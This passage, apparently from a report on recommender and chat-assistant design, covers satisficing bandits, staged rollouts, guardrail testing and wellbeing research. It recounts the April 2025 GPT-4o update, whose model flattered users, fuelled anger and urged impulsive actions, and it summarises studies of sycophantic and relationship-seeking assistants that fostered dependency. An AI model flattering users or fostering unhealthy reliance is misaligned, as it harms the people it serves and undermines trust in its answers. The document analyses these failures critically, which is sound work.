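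Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS) uses one formula for both situations. For each option $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of times the software has tried it, $N$ the total number of trials, $\bar r_i$ the average reward so far and $S$ the threshold. The software picks the option with the highest

$$I_i = \frac{n_i}{N}\,(\bar r_i - S).$$

Suppose a video service is deciding what to show at the end of an episode, and asks viewers whether the session was worthwhile. After 100 trials it has these invented results:

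| Option | Trials | Worthwhile | $I$ with a threshold of 52% | $I$ with a threshold of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A menu | 60 | 55% | +1.8 | −3.0 |
| A short clip | 30 | 50% | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| The next episode | 10 | 40% | −1.2 | −2.0 |

With a threshold of 52%, only the menu has a positive score. Each further trial of the menu increases its share of all trials, which tends to raise its score, so the software settles on it. With a threshold of 60%, every option falls short. The next episode then has the highest score because the software has rarely tried it, even though viewers like it least.

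That is sensible early on, since ten trials are too few to rule an option out. But if no option can reach 60%, the software never stops doing it. It adjusts the trials until each option's share of them, multiplied by its shortfall from 60%, is the same for all three. If the true percentages are 55, 50 and 40, the shortfalls are 5, 10 and 20 points, so the long-run shares are 57% for the menu, 29% for the clip and 14% for the next episode, the worst option. With a threshold of 100%, the shares are 38%, 34% and 28%, which is not much better than choosing at random.

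Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which software chose among eight options with random chances of success. When they set the threshold halfway between the best option and the second best, RS had less regret than an improved version of SAT-UCB. When they set it at 100%, the software kept exploring, and the regret of ordinary RS rose at a constant rate.

The first result makes the method look better than it is, because a designer who knew the halfway point would already know almost everything the bandit is supposed to find out. The threshold can also be too low. At 45%, the service might settle on the short clip and never move to the menu. A satisficer is supposed to do that, but it counts as regret on the optimiser's measure.

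#### Lowering the threshold from evidence

Simon's house seller lowers his price when no buyer will meet it. Shinriki and colleagues give RS a similar rule. Let $g$ be the option with the best average so far. For every other option $j$, the software calculates

$$\tau_j = e^{-n_j D_j}, \qquad S_j = \bar r_g + \frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\,(\bar r_g - \bar r_j).$$

Here $D_j$ measures how poorly the results for $j$ fit the idea that $j$ is really as good as $g$. As evidence against $j$ builds up, $\tau_j$ shrinks towards zero and $S_j$ falls towards the best average. The software takes the highest $S_j$ as its new threshold, unless the original threshold is lower.

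In the example with a threshold of 60%, 30 trials of the short clip aren't enough to change anything. If the averages stay the same after 300 trials of the clip and 100 of the next episode, the threshold falls to 56.4%. After 3,000 and 1,000 trials, it is just above 55%, and the software gives nearly everyone the menu. In the simulations with a threshold of 100%, this version had less regret than the improved SAT-UCB. Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that the rule is the best, and the guarantee for RS with a fixed, well-placed threshold doesn't apply to it.

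As with hotel searches, automatically relaxing a requirement is better suited to a target, such as one for worthwhile sessions, than to a limit on harm. If every option causes too many unplanned late nights, the software should report this to the team instead of relaxing the limit.

#### Where bandits fit

Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, extend risk-sensitive satisficing to choices that depend on the situation, such as the user's history or the time of day. They have recommender systems in mind, and say that developers in industry tend to prioritise reaching a target over optimising because optimising takes so much exploration. Their method had less regret than the others they tried, but they tested it on artificial data and space shuttle sensor readings, neither of which involves people whose tastes change in response to what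 they see.

A bandit also needs quick feedback. Users can answer the menu at the end of an episode within seconds, but most of the polarisation data in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge came from surveys weeks or months apart, which is too slow for moving users from one algorithm to another. Stray and colleagues also put one question a week into people's feeds. They got only about 1,600 to 2,700 answers to each question over the whole study and found no significant effects, so a bandit that relied on those answers would mostly have been responding to noise.

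Once a bandit settles on an option, it collects little evidence about the others. This hardly matters for the end of an episode. But a team choosing a whole ranking algorithm also needs good estimates for the candidates it rejects, so that it can see the frontier and reconsider if the thresholds change. It should keep a fixed share of users on each candidate until the test is over, and use a bandit only for small choices within the chosen algorithm.

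## Changing a live system in small steps

A team that has chosen a new ranking algorithm must introduce it to millions of people without knowing how they will respond over a year. The team can replace the old system all at once, or move to the new one gradually, checking the results along the way. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the best-known case for gradual change in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), an article about how government officials choose policies.

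### Root and branch

Lindblom contrasted a "root" method, which works out every decision from fundamentals, with a "branch" method, which compares the present policy with a few others close to it. The two differ in several ways, according to the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*:

| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Officials settle them first, then look for the means | Officials choose values and policies together |
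| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to an agreed end | Analysts agree on it, though they may disagree about the end |
| Scope | Covers every important factor | Leaves out important outcomes, options and values |
| Use of theory | Often heavy | Light, because comparisons do most of the work |

The branch method is useful when objectives conflict because it tests a policy by whether people can agree on it, even if they disagree about values. Suppose a video service considers switching off autoplay after midnight. It expects the change to reduce viewing by half a minute per user per day and to prevent one unplanned late night a week for three in every hundred users. A manager who worries about revenue and one who worries about sleep might both accept that exchange, even if they could never agree on a general rate for trading viewing time against sleep.

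Small steps also make mistakes easier to correct. *Incrementalism and Implementation*, a set of lecture notes from Harding University, explains that officials can learn from earlier steps what the next one will probably do, test their predictions, and adjust as they go.

The standard objection is that a series of small steps can stay close to a poor policy. Lindblom himself conceded that his method might overlook excellent policies that the previous steps don't suggest. Suppose a service wants to know how many titles to show on its home screen, and the true results (invented here) are:

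| Titles shown | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile sessions | 45% | 47% | 46% | 44% | 58% |

A team that starts with 40 suggestions and removes ten at a time will stop at 30, because 20 is worse. It won't discover that viewers would much prefer a single good suggestion.

Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, argued in 1964 that small changes are enough only if the present policy is already fairly satisfactory and the problems and the means of tackling them change slowly. A feed whose operator has spent years maximising watch time may not meet the first condition.

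In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied to his critics that a quick succession of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large reform. Software teams can release a change every week, so this argument suits them better than it suits most governments. But moving faster doesn't get a team from 30 titles to one if every step in between looks like a mistake. Lindblom also accepted that analysts need some broad, speculative thinking about distant possibilities. An experiment with very different candidates, like the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, can test the resulting ideas.

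Software also allows another kind of small step, a large change for a small number of people. The service could show 1% of its users a single title without first trying 20 or 10.

### Why the first step can be cheap

Suppose a service ranks purely for engagement, and let $x$ measure how far it moves from there towards what users say they value, from 0 to 1. Suppose also that

$$\text{engagement} = 100 - 50x^2, \qquad \text{user value} = 50 + 20x.$$

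| $x$ | Engagement | User value | Engagement lost per point of user value gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | |
| 0.1 | 99.5 | 52 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 54 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 95.5 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 60 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 2.50 |

Moving to $x = 0.1$ lowers engagement by 0.5 points and raises user value by 2, while moving to $x = 0.5$ lowers engagement by 12.5 points and raises user value by only 10. The slope of the engagement curve is $-100x$, which is zero at the maximum, so a small move away from it barely reduces engagement. User value rises by a constant 20 points per unit of $x$. If the team values a point of each equally, it should stop at $x = 0.2$, where the two slopes cancel out.

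This argument depends on several assumptions:

- The service must really be at maximum engagement. If it has already moved to 0.3, the next 0.1 costs 3.5 points.
- The maximum must be a smooth peak. If engagement is highest because autoplay is on for everyone at all hours and there is nothing left to switch on, the slope there needn't be zero, and the first step can cost as much as later ones.
- User value must start rising immediately, in a direction that the team can identify.

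The potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues breaks the second assumption. In the earlier example, lowering the content's moreishness from 0.75, where sessions were longest, to 0.70 shortens them from 13 items to 12.3, a loss of 5%, and raises the net value of a session from zero to 0.67. That is still a good exchange for users, but it isn't cheap for the company. (The company does get further away from the point at which everyone leaves.)

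The effects of small steps are also hard to measure. Suppose engagement varies between users with a standard deviation of 100 points, as large as the average, and user value varies with a standard deviation of 20. Under the sample-size formula used for wellbeing surveys, detecting the gain at $x = 0.1$ takes about 1,600 users per group, but detecting the loss takes about 628,000. If the team halves the step, it needs sixteen times as many users to detect the loss, because the loss shrinks with the square of the step.

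### PEAR: a small sacrifice that ends

A team can sometimes give up engagement briefly to learn what each person likes. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) analyses a platform that shows two items per visit and doesn't know which of its users have unusual tastes. The user picks one item or leaves. Everyone likes popular items about equally. A small fraction $f$ of users are fans of a niche type, which they value at $(1-f)/f$, and everyone else values it at −1. If $f$ is 1%, fans value it at 99. The niche type's average value over all users is zero, so popular items look better.

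Engagement is the chance that the user picks something, and the user's mood adds randomness to each choice. If popular items have a value of 1, users who see two of them pick one on 84% of visits. Replacing one with a niche item reduces this to about 76% for users who aren't fans of it. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items. Fans already pick something on most visits, so finding them gains the platform few extra picks.

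Their alternative, called PEAR, works like this:

1. Show one popular item and one niche item.
2. After each choice, update the probability that this user is a fan.
3. If the probability falls below $f$, where it started, show two popular items from then on. Otherwise keep showing the mixture.

When fans of niche items are rare and value those items very highly, they nearly always pick them, while other people do so on only about 9% of visits. The platform can therefore usually stop testing someone after one visit. How much total engagement it loses depends on how much weight it gives later visits, which the model represents with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, each visit counts for 1% less than the one before, and with a factor of zero, only the first visit counts.

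| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The small loss is believable, because one slightly worse visit hardly matters among hundreds. The benefit depends much more on the assumptions. With $f$ at 1%, average user value rises by about half because one user in a hundred gets something roughly a hundred times as good as a popular item, while everyone else keeps what they had before. If those users valued the niche item at 5 instead of 99, the average gain would be less than 2%.

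Besbes and colleagues also ran numerical tests in which the platform didn't know how users' values were distributed. A simpler policy, which shows everyone a mixture for a fixed number of visits and then follows their choices, again produced much more user value with very little loss of engagement. None of this involved real users, and the model measures engagement only by whether someone picks an item, not by how long they spend on it.

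### Releasing a change

For a real service, a careful release of the midnight autoplay change might go like this:

1. Write down the benefit the team expects (fewer unplanned late nights), the guardrail metrics, and how long the test will last. A guardrail metric is a measure that the change must not worsen by more than a stated margin, such as a 1% loss of viewing time.
2. Release the change to 1% of users for a few days, to catch crashes and broken buttons.
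3. Run an A/B test on a larger group for at least four weeks.
4. Extend the change to 25%, 50% and then 98% of users, and check the guardrails before each extension.
5. Keep the last 2% on the old version for six months, then compare them with everyone else.

The team should also decide beforehand what result would make it reverse the change, and who can order the reversal. Reversing a software change is usually quick. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

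The guardrails should protect users as well as the company. If the only guardrail is viewing time, the team could release a series of changes that each slightly reduce users' sleep, and nothing would stop them.

#### Showing that a change does little harm

The team needs a non-inferiority test for a guardrail, because an ordinary significance test may fail to detect a loss only because the experiment was too small. One common method is to calculate the 95% confidence interval for the change's effect on the guardrail metric, and pass the change only if the whole interval is better than the largest permitted loss.

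Here are four invented results for viewing time, with a permitted loss of 0.5%:

| Estimated change | 95% interval | Statistically significant fall? | Passes the non-inferiority test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10% | −0.69% to +0.49% | No | No |
| −0.10% | −0.30% to +0.10% | No | Yes |
| −0.25% | −0.45% to −0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| −0.80% | −1.00% to −0.60% | Yes | No |

The top row comes from a small experiment that couldn't rule out a loss of 0.6%. In the third row, the change almost certainly reduces viewing, but by an amount the team had decided to accept.

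If viewing time has a standard deviation as large as its average, a change with no effect needs about 628,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. A change that reduces viewing time by 0.5% will almost always fail, so a team that expects a loss of that size has to set a larger margin and justify it. A wellbeing app with 5,000 users could only rule out losses of about 8% or more.

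Every extra guardrail makes a harmless change harder to release. If the change has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 guardrails, and their errors are independent, it has about a 1% chance of passing them all. With five guardrails, the chance is 33%. A team therefore does better with a few guardrails that matter, each tested on enough users.

#### How permitted losses add up

Suppose the team makes ten changes, and each one costs the permitted 0.5%. The service keeps

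$$0.995^{10} \approx 0.951,$$

or 95.1% of its original level. After 50 such changes, about a year's work for a team that releases one a week, it keeps 77.8%. No single release broke the rule. Most changes won't cost the full amount, and some will bring gains, but the rule by itself doesn't prevent the decline.

The team could limit the total loss across the series. If ten changes may together cause a 1% loss, each gets a margin of about 0.1%. That margin is five times as strict and takes 25 times as many users to test, or 16 million in each group, which few services have.

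A long-term holdout group is more practical because it measures all the changes at once. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep one for this purpose. If a service with 10 million users holds back 100,000 of them, and viewing time varies as before, it can measure the combined effect to within about 0.6 percentage points. This is enough to detect a 5% decline, but not a single loss of 0.5%.

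Adding up the ten A/B results isn't a good substitute for the holdout comparison, because teams release the changes that tested well, and some of those did so by chance. But the holdout comparison won't identify which change caused the harm. To find out, the team has to reverse the most likely causes for randomly chosen users.

Holdouts can also harm the people in them by delaying a helpful change. If switching off autoplay helps people sleep, 2% of users go without that help for six months. The team can end the holdout early if a change clearly prevents harm.

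### When short tests mislead

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) distinguishes the effect a company observes during an experiment from the effect once users have changed their behaviour in response. For example, people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general.

Suppose that showing more ads immediately raises revenue by 3%, but users gradually become less willing to click, until clicks per ad are 5% lower. If the drop after $t$ days is $5\% \times (1 - e^{-t/60})$, the results are:

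| Days since the change | Drop in clicks per ad | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +3.0% |
| 14 | 1.0% | +1.9% |
| 52 | 2.9% | 0% |
| 90 | 3.9% | −1.0% |
| Eventually | 5.0% | −2.2% |

A two-week A/B test would show an average gain of about 2.4%, and the company would release a change that loses money. (These numbers are invented, but Google's researchers found that curves of this shape fitted their users' learning reasonably well.)

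Running the test for longer doesn't completely solve the problem. The immediate effect of the ads also varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and those variations can be larger than the learning that the team wants to measure. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways round this:

- **Treat both groups the same afterwards.** After several months, Google showed the same ads to the treatment and control groups. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned during the experiment.
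- **Compare old and new recipients.** Each day, Google also showed the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old one. On that day, they and the long-term treatment group saw the same version, so the difference between them reflected their histories. Google could follow the learning as it happened, without waiting for the experiment to end.

A video service could use the first method for autoplay. After three months, it would switch late-night autoplay back on for the treatment group. If those users still stopped watching earlier than the control group, they would have formed a new habit.

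Google changed its products because of this work. In 2011 it changed its ad-ranking formula to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business. This account comes from Google's own staff. Each long-term study took about three months, so they had few data points. They tracked browsers through cookies, and browsers that keep the same cookie for months may not be typical. But ad quality reliably predicted how users' behaviour changed, which makes it less likely that the results came from using long-lived cookies.

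Later evidence on ads is mixed. Huang and colleagues (2018) varied the number of audio ads on the music service Pandora for 21 months and found that the more ads people heard, the fewer hours they listened. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to track how people's behaviour changed over time at different ad levels. But Sahni and Zhang (2024) found that people who saw more ads on a search engine were more satisfied with it, and Collis and his co-authors found no significant difference in how much Facebook was valued by ordinary users and by a holdout group that never saw ads. Google's experience therefore doesn't show that fewer ads are always better. There is a stronger case for measuring over months, because a team can't know beforehand how users will learn to respond to ads.

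#### Notifications

Phone notifications can mislead a team in a similar way, because they bring people back today but may annoy them by next month. In his practitioner's review *Push Notifications*, Eugene Yan warns that people who get too many unwelcome messages may ignore them, turn them off or delete the app. The company then permanently loses that way of reaching them.

Suppose extra notifications raise visits by 2%, but each week 1% of the remaining recipients turn notifications off and then visit 10% less than they originally did. After two weeks, visits are still up by 1.8%. After six months, they are down by about 0.8%, and removing the extra notifications won't restore the visits lost from people who turned notifications off. In *Assessing incrementalism*, Leslie Pal re-examines one of Lindblom's basic assumptions, that officials can reverse incremental decisions. That assumption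 is unsafe for notifications.

Instagram found that it could send far fewer. Its earlier software predicted how likely someone was to click on a notification about new stories, and sent it if the chance was high enough. But as Meta's *Machine learning helps Instagram improve notifications* (2022) points out, very active users are likely to find those stories anyway. Take two people, with invented numbers:

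| | Clicks if notified | Opens the app without a notification | Opens the app with one | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very active user | 60% | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Occasional user | 15% | 10% | 18% | 8 points |

The click model would notify the very active user first, although the notification makes much more difference to the occasional user. Instagram switched to estimating that difference. According to Meta (2022), it then sent substantially fewer notifications than under the click model, with no decline in engagement. The main fault was using clicks as the proxy, and a longer test of the click model wouldn't have corrected it. The strength of the evidence for "no decline" depends on how small a decline the experiment could detect.

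### Fixing one problem at a time

Platforms already change their systems in small steps, though usually in response to problems. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) reviewed how companies had modified their recommenders in *What are you optimizing for?* and found a common pattern. Designers notice something bad, such as clickbait, and define it. Human labellers or users supply examples, and engineers train a classifier on them. The engineers then adjust the ranking so that people see less of that content.

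This has worked for a range of problems, but companies tend to deal with them one at a time, and often only after they are widespread. A solution can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. If a company switches from ranking by clicks to ranking by time in the app, clickbait may decline while compulsive use increases. Each cycle of research, labelling and training takes months or years. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect them and people they know.

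Lindblom's answer to the charge that small steps leave out important values was that, in a democracy, most interests have some group watching over them, so what one agency neglects another will take up. This defence is weaker inside a company, which may have a team for advertising revenue but none for users' sleep. An employee with the power to stop a release on behalf of users' wellbeing would help, as would a guardrail that covers wellbeing.

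Stray, Vendrov and colleagues also suggest showing people a summary of what the system recommended and how they used it over the past month, giving them time to reflect, and asking how well it matched their goals. A service could use the answers as a guardrail. The answers would cover problems that nobody at the company had thought to define, although the company couldn't tell the cause from a falling score alone.

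### What tests on individual users miss

An A/B test compares users who get a change with users who don't, on the assumption that neither group affects the other. Content producers make that assumption doubtful. Suppose some producers pad their videos to gain watch time, and a new formula cuts views of padded videos by 30% among the users who get it. In a test on 1% of users, a producer who pads loses 0.3% of their views and probably doesn't notice. After a full release, the same producer loses 30% and responds, but the test can't show whether they will make shorter videos or find a new trick.

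A larger test can produce a different error. If half the users have the new formula, producers may respond with shorter videos, or with angrier posts if the formula rewards those, but both groups see them, so the difference between the groups shrinks. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in Google's work, where experiments on users can't capture how advertisers and publishers react. A team can avoid this error by changing the formula for everyone in some countries or language communities and not in others, provided that each has mostly its own producers. But there are far fewer countries than users, so the results are less precise.

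Users also influence each other through the ranking. If a few early readers happen to like a post, the software shows it to more people, who add more likes. An equally good post without those early likes may rarely be seen. In an ordinary A/B test, both groups' likes usually go into the same totals, which makes the effect of each ranking rule harder to measure.

*A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney et al., 2026) describes a registered trial on a Bluesky news feed run by the company Graze. The trial randomly divides about 9,000 users among nine parallel versions of the feed, or worlds. Each of three ranking rules runs in three of these worlds, and users' likes and other actions affect the ranking only in their own world. If the same post succeeds in one world and fails in another under the same rule, much of the difference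 must be due to luck.

The first rule is the feed's existing one, based on interactions within each world. The other two divide a post's interactions by the number of times people have seen it, so a post doesn't win merely because the feed has already shown it to many people. That creates a problem with new posts, because one like from two views is a rate of 50%. The researchers therefore pull each rate towards the average, lightly under one rule and heavily under the other. If the average rate is 4% and the software adds ten imaginary views at that rate, the new post scores

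$$\frac{1 + 0.4}{2 + 10} \approx 11.7\%.$$

With 100 imaginary views, a figure invented for the heavier version, it scores 4.9%. Light smoothing gives unknown posts a chance sooner but makes their scores depend more on the first few readers. The main hypothesis is that rules which spread attention more evenly may also make success less predictable.

The researchers judge a post's quality mainly by how often people interact with it in a separate chronological feed, where the experimental rankings have less influence. They will compare quality, likes, visits and the concentration of attention under each rule. Posts leave the feed after 48 hours, so the researchers can observe many short contests in the three months from 23 June to 23 September 2026. The full trial ends in March 2027. In October 2026 the registry still listed it as "in development", with no results.

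Even good results would not show how producers would adapt. News outlets publish the same posts to all nine worlds, and each world has only about 1,000 users, so an outlet has little reason to change its headlines to suit any one of them.

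## Chat assistants and wellbeing apps

A chat assistant writes each answer itself, so it has no outside producers who might adapt to its ranking. But it also has no catalogue to check in advance. Raters can score a popular video once, and a video service can reuse that score every time it considers recommending the video. A reply to someone's worry about their marriage is written only for that conversation, so raters can't score it beforehand.

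The user may also be in distress. Someone who writes that they can't see the point of going on needs a good answer the first time, however good the average answer is. Pleasing the user in the moment can also conflict with helping them in the long run. A person who describes a quarrel with their sister will probably like a reply that takes their side, but a question about what the sister thought might help them more.

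Such conversations are a small part of what people do with assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. But many people have them occasionally. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them used general-purpose assistants, not companion apps.

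### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of an assistant trained partly on approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, which cover whether the replies are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

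The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy here means flattering users or agreeing with them when they don't deserve it.)

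Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.20 more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.08. If a team tests each change separately, the honest reply still leads by 0.12 every time. With all three changes in place, the flattering reply leads by 0.04.

OpenAI did test the combined model before launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
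| Evaluations on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A launch test for sycophancy | There wasn't one |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back the update, and it launched because users had responded well. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The service had 500 million weekly users, and the two-day rollout left little time to check for problems between stages.

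In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it also committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the problem cannot be measured precisely. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback.

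#### What approval selects

Asking more users which model they preferred probably wouldn't have caught the problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled assistants, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant tended to praise its objective advice.

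In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic assistant and others with a neutral one. By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure as exploratory, but it favours the neutral assistant, unlike the preference test.

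User feedback is still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The main problem is treating a thumbs-up as equally good evidence that something went right.

#### A warning as a threshold

Before April 2025, good A/B results could outweigh the concerns of OpenAI's testers. Under the company's new commitment, those concerns act more like a threshold, but it is difficult to decide how serious a concern must be to block a release.

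Suppose five testers judge each update independently, and each has a 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless update and a 50% chance of feeling uneasy about a sycophantic one (invented figures again):

| Rule | Harmless updates blocked | Sycophantic updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One uneasy tester is enough | 41% | 97% |
| Two are needed | 8% | 81% |

The first rule would delay so many harmless updates that managers would soon start making exceptions. A team could instead run a further test of the specific worry if one tester is uneasy, and hold the launch until that test is complete if two are. OpenAI's testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, so the team would have needed to ask them exactly what felt wrong as part of the follow-up. The post-mortems also don't report how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and a company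 would need to know this before choosing between the rules.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

The GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, so it provides little evidence of what months of conversation do to people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment on this question for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

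The study found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition, but usage wasn't randomised, so heavy use may have caused loneliness or resulted from it.

The null result doesn't rule out small effects. By the sample-size formula for two groups, about 327 people for each way of communicating is enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, but few changes to a feed have effects that large. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

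Other trials had a comparison group without a chatbot. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-semester students. Each day for two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. In Guingrich and Graziano's (2025) *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 people either chatted with a companion bot or played word games for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the bot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

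The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which people felt less lonely right after talking to a chatbot than right before. This is compatible with the longer trials, because a conversation can lift someone's mood for an hour without making them less lonely two weeks later.

#### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using a browser extension to block 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes.

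Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. These participants also saw more people in person and reported more social support. The effects on their emotional state and on how long they worked were not significant. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among those who answered a follow-up survey.

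Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's comments mentioned turning to people like this, and 42.3% described little or no change in their social lives. People with older accounts benefited more, while daily hours of use made no difference. That complicates the finding by Fang and colleagues that heavy users fared worse.

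A few features of the experiment weaken the result. Participants may have expected to feel better, as people giving up Facebook may have. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the other group, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed. The researchers had also planned the study to detect an effect of at least 0.3, so a smaller effect that reached significance may well be an overestimate. Everyone in the study had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, which someone who depends on it might refuse.

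If the effect is real, thumbs-down ratings would not detect the problem. Someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT is satisfied with the answer, and no reward signal records that they would otherwise have phoned their mother. Contact with other people is an omitted objective, like community wellbeing in the four-objective recommender.

#### Friendliness in different doses

Kirk and colleagues tested how warm an assistant should be. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, personal disclosures and claims to have feelings. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely friendly, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

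The table gives the difference between the relationship-seeking versions and the relationship-avoiding ones, in points out of 100:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

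The friendly versions lost much of their appeal over the month, but people became sadder about parting from them. There was no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics.

For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed what Kirk and colleagues call signs of dependency, meaning that they grew sadder about parting with the assistant while liking it less. This isn't a clinical diagnosis. 23% of the whole sample fitted the pattern, including many people who used cold versions.

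Moderately friendly assistants were the most engaging and also produced the most attachment. A developer who tunes warmth to maximise ratings will therefore end up near the level that produces the most attachment. Developers also commonly train on ratings from single conversations, which overstate how engaging people will find a friendly assistant after a month.

Longer studies are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI about a year apart and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and participants had chosen to use the service rather than being assigned to it.

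### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the flattering update went out. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that the model shouldn't flatter people or foster engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest.

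A few of these rules work as thresholds. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should always direct a user to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, regardless of what the deploying business has asked for. The document's absolute prohibitions are stricter, but they concern dangers such as mass-casualty weapons, not dependence.

The rules on dependence leave more to judgement. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. A shopkeeper who gets a spreadsheet formula from Claude every week may be happy never to learn how to write one, but a student preparing for an exam probably wouldn't be. Claude can give emotional support to someone who seeks it, but it should also care whether they have people to turn to.

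A fixed limit on hours or messages would be easier to audit, but it would treat a blind user who relies on an assistant all day the same as someone who has stopped seeing friends. With a flexible rule, an outsider can rarely say that a particular conversation broke it.

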